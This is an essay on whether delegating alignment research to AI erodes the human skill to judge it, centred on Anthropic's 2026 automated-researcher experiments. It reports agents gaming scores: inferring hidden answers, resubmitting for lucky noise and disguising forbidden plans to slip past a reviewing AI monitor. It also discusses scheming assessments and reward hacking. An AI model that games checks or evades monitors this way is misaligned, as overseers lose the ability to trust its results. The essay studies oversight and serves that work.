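# How delegating alignment research to AI could erode the human skill needed to judge it

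## Why people who hand over research may lose the ability to judge it

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to find out whether they do. Researchers now delegate a growing share of it to AI systems, which write code, run experiments and draft analyses. The researchers check this work to varying degrees and decide which results to believe, so they need to be able to tell sound work from unsound work. People usually learn to do that by doing research themselves, and researchers who delegate get less practice. Delegation could therefore erode the skill they need to check the AI's work.

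Engineers and psychologists raised this concern decades ago about process plants and cockpits, where machines did the work and people were responsible for the result. Alignment is an unusual case because the people who check the AI's work are also deciding how far to trust the AI.

### What alignment researchers do, and how the handover grows

Alignment concerns what a system tries to do, as distinct from how capable or how moral it is. A system that skilfully runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer, in an example from Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

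Much alignment research is experimental. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) lists some typical studies. In one, researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. In another, they trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning, which hid the model's cheating without stopping it. Studies like these take a lot of ordinary work, including writing, running and fixing code and analysing the results.

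Someone also has to decide what to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can directly observe whether a very capable system would behave well if it had the chance to do serious harm, because giving it that chance would be unsafe. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as the system's score on an honesty test or signals from inside the model, and then judge how much these reveal about how the system would behave. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, considers designing such measures often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. He also expects it to be harder to automate than the experiments, because both AI systems and people have little guidance on what counts as progress.

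Coding and running experiments were the first research tasks people handed to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that entered the company's codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers by then shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Both figures cover all of the company's engineering. In alignment research specifically, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied failures that public benchmarks already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents propose methods for mitigating these failures, train models with those methods and test the results.

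Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketch how the handover would grow from there. Many copies of the current AI, Agent N, work with human researchers to align its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. At first, people set the targets, judge how far the results generalise and put the assessment together. Later, the agents propose the research directions and the measures, and increasingly write the assessment too. People still steer and allocate resources, but they come to resemble a funding body reading reports from the projects it paid for.

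Each round ends with a decision about whether to go further, but there is no agreed test for making it. The alignment researchers a Transformer reporter asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do safety research on its own. Bowkis and colleagues note in a footnote that if Agent N+1 will do alignment research too, its assessors must also estimate whether anyone will be able to assess that research well enough to judge the generation after it. If a team is losing its ability to judge research, its estimate has to account for that loss.

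People might keep formal authority over decisions for some time after they have stopped being an effective check. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, treats both as matters of degree, and describes a possible period in which people have handed over trust but not decisions.

### The parts of evaluative skill

Evaluative skill is the ability to tell whether a piece of research is sound, what it shows and what it leaves out. It has at least four parts, which can improve or decline separately.

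One skill they may lose is spotting bugs and artefacts (results that come from the set-up rather than the thing under study). Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test can read the name, so its good behaviour is very weak evidence that it doesn't scheme. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, and a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

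Another skill is knowing what a normal result looks like. In *Vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described supervising Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, through a particle physics calculation suited to a second-year graduate student. After three days he had a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots that matched expectations. When he read it, a term containing the logarithm of 3 seemed off, and after questioning it he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree. In a later plot, Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty because the resulting band looked too wide, and had smoothed the curve. Schwartz also knew which cross-checks are standard in his field, and each of them turned up more bugs. Even so, he did not see at first that the central formula, on which the rest of the paper depended, was wrong because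 Claude had carried it over from a different physical system. Confirming the error took him hours.

Another skill is judging whether a measure fits the question. A team that trains a model until it does well on an honesty test may learn only that the model does well on that test. To notice this, a reviewer needs some idea of how else the model could have earned its score. The well-known way is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

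The last part is weighing a body of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is safe. Together they would make a strong case if they were independent. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models acquire their behaviour, and that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails, even though a referee would find no mistake in any single paper.

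Routine work plausibly teaches people to spot bugs and to sense what a normal result looks like. Schwartz was glad to be rid of chores such as fitting curves and running statistical checks, but he called them one of the main ways graduate students learn. In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an astrophysicist reads Schwartz's story as proof of this, arguing that he distrusted the logarithm because he had worked out similar terms by hand for years. The astrophysicist adds that nobody can tell beforehand which chores will be instructive, since a researcher may learn only years later which afternoon of debugging taught something fundamental.

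Choosing measures and weighing evidence depend less on coding. A person might learn these skills by watching measures fail, arguing with colleagues or reading widely. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, expects execution to take little effort while framing questions and strategic judgment remain the bottleneck, making senior researchers with good taste more valuable. If so, delegation might even give people more time to practise the harder parts. But people learn best from practice when someone can tell them whether they were right, which is often impossible for these skills. When Anthropic researchers built TASTE, a benchmark of how well AI models judge safety research proposals, they had to look for cases on which experienced researchers agreed, because people often disagreed about which proposal was better.

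### The argument and where it comes from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how people lose skills they hand over to machines. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants where automatic controls had replaced manual ones and operators stayed on to watch them and take over when something went wrong. She worried that these operators would lose the knowledge they needed to take over. She argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they learn how a plant behaves only by using what they know and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching would not be enough, because trainees without practical exercises would understand little of it and remember less.

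After years of monitoring, a skilled operator might therefore be out of practice, yet he would have to step in just when the plant was behaving oddly and the job called for more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that this problem was hidden in the first generation of automated plants because the people monitoring them were former manual operators who still had their old skills. Later operators would not have those skills. She thought that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene, might need the largest investment in training.

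Some of this transfers to research better than the rest. A person reviewing an experiment does not have to steady a plant within seconds, and can put the paper down and return to it next week. Bainbridge's remarks on manual dexterity, and on the impossibility of watching a quiet display attentively for more than about half an hour, matter less here. What she wrote about knowledge carries over almost unchanged. For alignment research the argument runs as follows:

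1. Judging research takes skill.
2. People gain and keep that skill by practising research.
3. Delegation takes the practice away.
4. As AI systems become more capable, a wrong judgment about them costs more.

If all four hold, people's judgment declines over the same years in which their mistakes become more expensive.

Few would dispute that judging research takes skill, and anyone can test this by giving experts and novices the same flawed paper. The claim that this skill depends on practice is also empirical, but it is unclear how much a trained researcher would lose in, say, a year without practice, and whether the skill would come back. Whether delegation removes the practice depends on what people do instead. Someone who reviews thirty AI-run experiments a month sees more results than someone who runs two, and reviewing may be practice of a kind. The astrophysicist's answer is that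 every physics student who has read the solutions and then failed the exam knows the difference between following an answer and finding one. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is for a researcher who solved such problems for ten years before delegating them.

The claim about rising stakes is partly a forecast. Carlsmith supports it by noting that when a flaw slips through in research on making AI more capable, a training run fails and the team tries again, whereas after missing a flaw in the case for a model's safety, the developer may deploy a dangerous system and might not get another try. The argument also rests on the usually unstated assumption that nothing will replace the lost skill. AI tools that help people check work, which researchers discuss as scalable oversight, might replace it.

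The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) extends the argument to every AI system that a person has to oversee. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of drafting them, and raises the question of when that lawyer would lose the feel for a strategic omission. Anthropic has called a similar difficulty among its own staff the "paradox of supervision". However, the article doesn't measure lost skill, and its figures concern other problems. In the flight-simulator studies it cites, professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time when an automated system misled them, although they had the information they needed in front of them. Those errors show people deferring to a machine, which they may do even when their skills are intact. The article also compares the leading AI model, which scores about 94% on a set of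 doctoral-level science questions, with human experts, who score about 65%. Experts that far behind would struggle to check the model's answers however much they practised.

### Why people would still have to judge

Irving, Korbak and Hilton argue in *Automation collapse* (2024) that people would still have to do the work of assuring safety even if AI systems invented alignment methods and people kept whichever ones produced models that passed the tests. They compare three arrangements. People can write the overall method themselves and use AI to fill in details, let AI search for methods and look only at the experimental results, or read and check the AI's methods and reasoning directly.

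They argue that judging research only by its results ends up requiring people to write the method themselves. A passed test is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would have failed it, and somebody has to explain why it would have. That explanation must cover the AI doing the research, the environment it works in and the tests at the end. Anyone who can give it has in effect written a safety method, with AI filling in the details, and that method deserves the same scrutiny as any other. Otherwise, people have to study what the AI did and why, which relies more on human checking. For example, if an AI doing research finds a prompt that makes a model misbehave, a person has to understand in detail how the AI found it to know whether it reveals a real danger or is a contrived input that no user would type.

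Irving, Korbak and Hilton set aside another arrangement, in which people trust AI to know when it is right and do not check, because it requires more capable AI than these plans start with. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers that arrangement. One condition it sets is that the AIs be aligned and competent even on messy, conceptually confusing work that is hard to check, and someone has to decide whether they meet it.

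People can reach such a decision without following every step of the work. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can ask who wrote the book and how the publisher had it reviewed. Most evaluation combines the two. A detective believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect probably couldn't have invented such a consistent story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were superintelligent.

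A reviewer usually has good evidence about the process behind a human colleague's work, in particular that the colleague is trying to get the right answer. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so reviewers must rely more on the output, just when they may be getting worse at judging it. Carlsmith thinks researchers can build up evidence about the process by studying how AI behaviour generalises. If people can grade physics problems of the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level, test it on the second, and draw some inference about the third. This would reduce the work for people who review outputs, but it is itself experimental research, and somebody has to judge whether the inference holds.

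He is fairly hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can check, but much less hopeful about what he calls conceptual research, where the only way to evaluate a claim is to think and argue about it. Building a case for a model's safety is partly conceptual in this sense, because it means combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

### Different reasons why reviewers miss errors

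A reviewer who approves a flawed experiment may have lost a skill, but there are several other possible explanations. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice, as with Bainbridge's operators. Never-skilling is a newcomer's failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. The astrophysicist's essay illustrates never-skilling with two invented doctoral students, Alice and Bob, who each publish one solid paper in their first year. Alice struggled through hers, while Bob had an AI agent read, code and write for him. Their supervisor sees no difference between them, but without the agent Bob is still a beginner.

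Automation bias is people's tendency, whatever their skill, to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. Reviewers also lack time because AI produces research faster than people can read it, and Bowkis and colleagues expect them to catch less when they hurry. Some work was always too hard for people to judge reliably, with or without AI. Bainbridge raised a similar problem when she asked how a human monitor can tell which of a computer's decisions to accept if engineers installed it because human judgment was inadequate for those decisions.

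| Why the error got through | What would show it | Would more unaided practice help? |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | The reviewer does worse without AI than before delegation began | Yes |
| Never-skilling | Newcomers do worse without AI than earlier newcomers did at the same stage | Yes |
| Automation bias | The reviewer finds the error alone, but accepts it when a machine presents it | Not necessarily |
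| Lack of time | The reviewer finds the error when given more hours | Only by making review faster |
| Work always too hard to judge | Experts who never delegated miss it too, with ample time | Little |

Evidence that people overlook AI mistakes is weaker support than it may seem for the claim that delegating research erodes skill. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs, without warning them, to see whether they notice. Its author now doubts that this test would work in its current form. Even if it worked, it would measure only how many flaws reviewers miss at one moment. Detecting lost skill would require a comparison over time, or between people who delegate and people who do not.

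### How many errors get through

Better AI makes fewer mistakes, but if reviewers become less skilled at finding them, the number they miss may not fall. In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 research outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong outputs and miss the other 40. A better system produces another 1,000 outputs, of which only 50 are wrong, but the reviewers are now out of practice. They catch only 20% of the wrong outputs and again miss 40.

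In general, if there are N outputs, a share e of them are wrong and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, the number of errors that pass is

N × e × (1 − c).

Writing 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later, and holding the number of outputs fixed, fewer errors pass only if

e₁ × (1 − c₁) < e₀ × (1 − c₀).

For fewer errors to pass review, the error rate has to fall by a larger factor than the share of missed errors rises. In the example, the error rate halves and the share of missed errors doubles, from 40% to 80%, so the number that pass stays at 40. The error rate also limits how much harm a loss of skill can do. If the new system's error rate had been below 4%, fewer than 40 errors would have passed even if the reviewers had caught none.

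Volume changes the picture. If the better system produces 5,000 outputs instead of 1,000, at the same 5% error rate and 20% catch rate, 200 errors pass. To bring the number back to 40, the error rate would have to fall to 1%, or to 2% if the reviewers had kept their old catch rate of 60%. The cost of each missed error matters as well. With L for the average cost, expected harm falls only if

N₁ × e₁ × (1 − c₁) × L₁ < N₀ × e₀ × (1 − c₀) × L₀.

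In the example, the later period has five times the volume and twice the harm per error, so its expected harm is ten times that of the earlier period. The formula leaves out the benefit of the additional correct research, which could be large, and it simply adds up the harm from each error. But forty results that share one false assumption can overturn a safety assessment that might have stayed roughly right despite forty unrelated errors.

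The catch rate can also fall when reviewers have lost no skill. Suppose that of the original 100 errors, 60 were easy to spot and 40 were hard, and that reviewers caught all the easy ones and none of the hard ones. A better system then stops making 50 of the easy errors. Ten easy errors and 40 hard ones remain, so the error rate is 5%, the catch rate is 20% and 40 errors pass, exactly as before, but the reviewers are as skilled as they ever were. One reason to expect this pattern, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that training AI on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. To tell this apart from deskilling, a team would have to test its reviewers on the same planted errors (known mistakes inserted on purpose) before and after the handover.

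## AI agents that did alignment research at Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), did alignment research from the first idea to the measured result. In April nine AARs worked on one open problem, measured by a single score. In August teams of AARs tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. In both experiments, the agents' best methods scored higher than those of the human researchers Anthropic compared them with. People still chose what to measure and decided whether to believe the results.

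### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Nobody can study that situation directly yet, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a stand-in. A small language model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a larger one takes the place of the more capable AI. The procedure, which they developed at OpenAI, has three steps:

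1. Researchers train the small model on questions with correct answers and measure its accuracy. This is the weak performance.
2. The small model labels new questions, getting some of them wrong, and the researchers train the large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. The researchers train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling performance, which stands for everything the large model can do on the task.

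The "performance gap recovered" (PGR) is then

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling performance − weak performance).

A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small model that taught it, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large model would get 80% after learning from correct answers. If the large model gets 75% after learning from the small model's flawed labels, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

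A student model can outperform its weaker teacher because a large model can often do the task already, and the labels only have to bring out that ability. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they added a training term that strengthened the model's confidence in its own predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

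They also listed ways in which the stand-in may be too easy. A future system will probably know human behaviour well enough to imitate its supervisors' mistakes, while today's large models may not be able to easily imitate a small model's. Today's models were also trained on a great deal of text by people who could already do the tasks. Finally, calculating a PGR requires the correct answers, which would not be available for work that people cannot evaluate.

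### The April experiment

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in April 2026, describes giving this problem to AI agents. The researchers chose it because success can be measured with a single number, which is unusual in alignment research. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had four billion. On the main task, the student had to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

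The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic has since superseded. Each had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings, shared storage for code, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any predictions it submitted. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the workspaces. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data, and otherwise let it plan its own work. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

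The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the time the agents had. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test had in effect become a practice set.

Tests on other data are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' leading methods to maths and coding problems, adjusting settings but not changing the methods. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before any training, and those were much weaker for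 code.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The announcement describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. If the technical report is right, the method that scored 0.97 has had no production test. Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the production model's preferences between pairs of replies, which were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences too crudely, and they don't regard the result as a basic limit of the approach. They conclude that the agents tend to find methods that exploit features of the particular data and models they are given.

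### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the maths task, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On the coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs and read off the result. Others trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best. Agents also found a way to infer some of the hidden answers from small changes in the score the server returned.

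None of the authors had predicted any of this. When the authors patched the set-up, the agents found other ways around it. Limiting submissions helped only when the cap was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score.

The researchers noticed the gaming and disqualified the entries. They could not have detected it from the scores. They had also run the usual check for methods that exploit quirks of their data, which is to test them on data from a different source, but the maths and coding shortcuts worked there too. Somebody had to look at how a method got its result and recognise that the weak teacher had played no part in it. The researchers ended up using only the chat task for the main search, because it was harder to game, and kept maths and coding for testing whether methods transferred.

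### "Alien science"

The agents sometimes succeeded in research directions the researchers had expected to fail. One of the stranger methods, with a PGR of 0.75, scored each training example by how well the teacher's label fit the strong model's internal representation of similar examples, then discarded the lower-scoring half. The researchers called it alien, but its components are standard and a specialist can see why it might work.

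Anthropic uses "alien science" for a later stage, in which the agents' ideas are very hard for people to verify or contain faults that people struggle to catch. That stage had not arrived in April, when Wen and colleagues could still understand every method and spent far less time checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. But they expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if researchers select only for results, and at that point, they write, science "is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest training the agents to produce work that people can follow.

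### The August experiment

Chen and colleagues moved from one problem to ten well-known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief), compliance with disguised harmful requests, and revealing private information. For each failure, they chose a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, that showed it clearly. Five AARs, this time running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, saw the score and tried again.

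Between three and five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark the score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, compared with 33% under an ordinary average. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, school maths or instruction-following. For each failure, they hid a further benchmark from the agents, which had to test the same mechanism in a different setting. The hidden benchmark for deception had to test lying under pressure in new circumstances, because lying on a user's instructions is a different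 problem.

Before an agent could train anything, it had to write a "mini-paper" giving the motivation, related work, training objective and data source. The system froze this text before there were any results, so the agent could not adjust its reasoning to fit them. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and the mini-papers were meant to let people follow each one without rerunning it. An AI monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that trained on benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code did what the mini-paper described. AI also did much of the later reading, with Claude models rating the mini-papers for complexity and novelty.

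The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. The selected methods also did better on almost every failure in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' records and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A few had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing monitor. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that was detected, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

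#### The comparison with human researchers

The human baseline consisted of 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the research team then implemented. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction.

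The human researchers, however, never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. This was a large disadvantage because the score was a geometric mean, so a single benchmark that did not improve reduced the whole score to zero. An agent would see that result within the hour and change its method. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have produced stronger ideas.

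The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic's short summary of the August work reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. It also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. These two methods were similar, since both trained the model to give its own honest answer whether or not a user pressured it.

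#### Two versions of the claim

The blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, makes stronger claims than the paper. The paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Its abstract describes the human ideas as "one-shot", which the blog's abstract does not. The blog also states that the methods preserve general capability, while the paper states that they "largely" preserve it.

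Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and on five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the capability check because its samples were small and a drop counted only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. According to the paper, the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't certify that the model is as capable as before. Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes fixes that worked "without degrading capabilities".

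Another test came closer to the handover that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours devising training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best result closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions were about equally safe overall.

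### The judgments that stayed with people

In both experiments, people decided what the agents would work towards. For the April experiment, they looked for two models with a wide gap between them, a teacher that did better than chance, and data that was hard to solve with shortcuts. For the August experiment, they admitted a benchmark only after reading about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the answer key was right and that models giving bad responses were misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question.

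Telling misbehaviour from confusion plausibly depends on having seen a great many model responses. Someone could get that experience by reading transcripts, without ever writing training code. Choosing data that resists shortcuts seems to need more practice with experiments, and even the April researchers, who had that practice, needed the agents to show them where their data allowed shortcuts.

The ability to recognise a gamed result probably comes most directly from having run such experiments. Someone who has trained models on flawed labels has some sense of how much improvement to expect and how a model can score well for the wrong reason. Two of the April researchers had just spent a week tuning the same kind of method by hand. Their successors may not do that if agents can also set the baseline. By August, AI monitors were already doing part of the job of spotting gamed results, by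 checking each method against rules that people had written. Those rules still reflected what people had learned in April. For instance, agents now had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer infer answers from the score.

Someone then had to interpret the scores. Explaining why the method failed on Sonnet 4 required knowing the training system and where its signals tend to be weak. It takes statistical training to notice that the best of 150 noisy attempts will look better than it is, or that a capability check can miss a ten-point drop. A researcher might maintain that statistical skill without running experiments.

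All of this is inference from what the researchers did. Nobody tested which of these judgments a person could make without experience running experiments.

A separate set of runs suggests that even experienced researchers can misjudge such work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the alignment team at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes runs in which four to six Claude agents worked on an alignment task for about 16 hours, typically producing a couple of hundred submissions. The researcher in charge of one run reported that it had gone well. The team then questioned copies of the agents from different points in the run and found that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another was tuning directly against the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical entries to exploit noise in the score. The same questioning found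 stretches of real research in another run that the researcher had judged a failure.

The cheating in the first run was minor and didn't invalidate the overall result. An agent could also lie when questioned. But the team doesn't attribute the mistakes to a lack of skill. The logs are long and full of jargon that gets stranger as a run goes on, and the team suspects that researchers ask their own AI to search the logs for what they already expect to find.

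### Whether a benchmark can replace human judgment

The blog version of the August study briefly answers the worry about lost skill. It says that automated research can be dangerous where flawed human judgment lets errors through, but that in this case "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". Fatigue and lack of practice don't affect a benchmark as they do a human judge. If the benchmark can separate good methods from bad ones, it matters less whether the people reading the results could have produced them.

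The August results support this reply. The agents never saw the hidden benchmark, but their methods improved results on it for every failure. The improvements also appeared on larger models and in audits that weren't used to choose the methods. For a failure that people already understand and can measure in several ways, a good set of benchmarks seems to replace much of the judgment a reviewer would otherwise need to evaluate each method.

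The same study also gives evidence that much depended on the people who assembled the benchmarks. In one test, the researchers gave a team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it processes. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams, each scored on one benchmark for harmful requests, also made progress, but almost none of it carried over. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which benchmark will lead to a general fix.

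Another trap was that the easiest way for a model to look safer is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the top submission scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best admissible one, but the researchers rejected it because it failed their check for excessive refusals. They had added the check beforehand because they expected this problem. A team that hadn't expected it would have accepted the top submission and ended up with a less useful model.

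A positive benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. One low-ranked method for reducing deception improved slightly on its benchmarks, but the resulting model scored 8.1 in the Petri audit, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model, on a ten-point scale where higher is worse. The top-ranked method did no better in the audit than one from the middle of the ranking. The researchers looked at only four methods for each of two failures and offer several explanations for the results. The audit, like the benchmarks, is a proxy, and an AI model served as both auditor and judge.

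The paper no longer includes the sentence about the fallible human and refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". This description is fairer because people specified the benchmarks and evaluations. The paper adds that the findings may not extend to open-ended research, and that there may be no benchmark for a new or rare failure.

### Research tasks on which human judgment is unreliable

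Bowkis and colleagues argue that no benchmark can settle the most important parts of alignment research. They call a task crisp if success is easy to verify, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, since anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define a bus. Others are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test shows about how a model will behave in use.

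Their evidence that such tasks exist comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, with little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave the idea up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 work. Physicists corrected the mistake because they could keep testing, which alignment researchers may not be able to do. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, an essay on the same difficulty, argues that the more directly an experiment tests what researchers care about, the less safe it may be to run.

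Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that experiments can check because much of it looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Both Anthropic experiments fit that description fairly well. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that work that looks clear-cut involves many small, fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous response, and these choices affect how much the result is worth.

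#### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

They give five reasons to expect reviewers to miss more in research done by AI than in research done by humans. The Anthropic experiments are relevant to most of them.

- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** AI agents make errors that people would not, so reviewers don't think to check for them. In April none of the authors foresaw how the agents would game the score, although they did catch it afterwards.
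- **Training for approval.** The tendency of such training to leave in the errors people miss matters less for agents working towards a benchmark score, but they may exploit flaws in the benchmark instead.
- **Arguments people cannot follow.** A method for aligning a very capable system might rest on concepts that humans do not have. The April authors could still understand everything their agents proposed.
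- **Volume.** Hurried reviewers catch less, and August's agents already produced more methods than people could check by rerunning.
- **Shared errors.** Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used a single published technique. When the researchers started five agents from five different human ideas, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

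The comparison with human research is still a prediction. Neither experiment counted the errors that reviewers missed in the agents' work and in similar work by people.

People also designed every measure the agents worked towards, including the PGR. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design such measures later. A hidden flaw in one would then affect all the research that relied on it.

#### Adding up evidence that is not independent

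A shared assumption can badly distort an overall safety assessment, as in the earlier example of ten studies that rest on one theory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance the model is scheming starts at 50%, and that each study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. If all ten results are reassuring and the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety double with each study and end at 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%.

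Now suppose that all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model would produce reassuring results as often as a safe one. Ten reassuring results are then less likely from a scheming model than from a safe one only by a factor of

0.8 × (1/1,024) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.2.

The odds in favour of safety are about 5 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 17%. A hundred more studies built on the same theory would barely change this estimate. It depends almost entirely on the 20%, which is a judgment about the theory and doesn't come from any benchmark.

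Real cases are harder because reviewers may not know which assumptions the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can be linked even when no two of them appear to be, and that the links can change suddenly if a new model gains an ability that many studies assumed it lacked. Asking an agent to pick the few studies that matter would make the calculation easier, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

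#### What this has to do with lost skill

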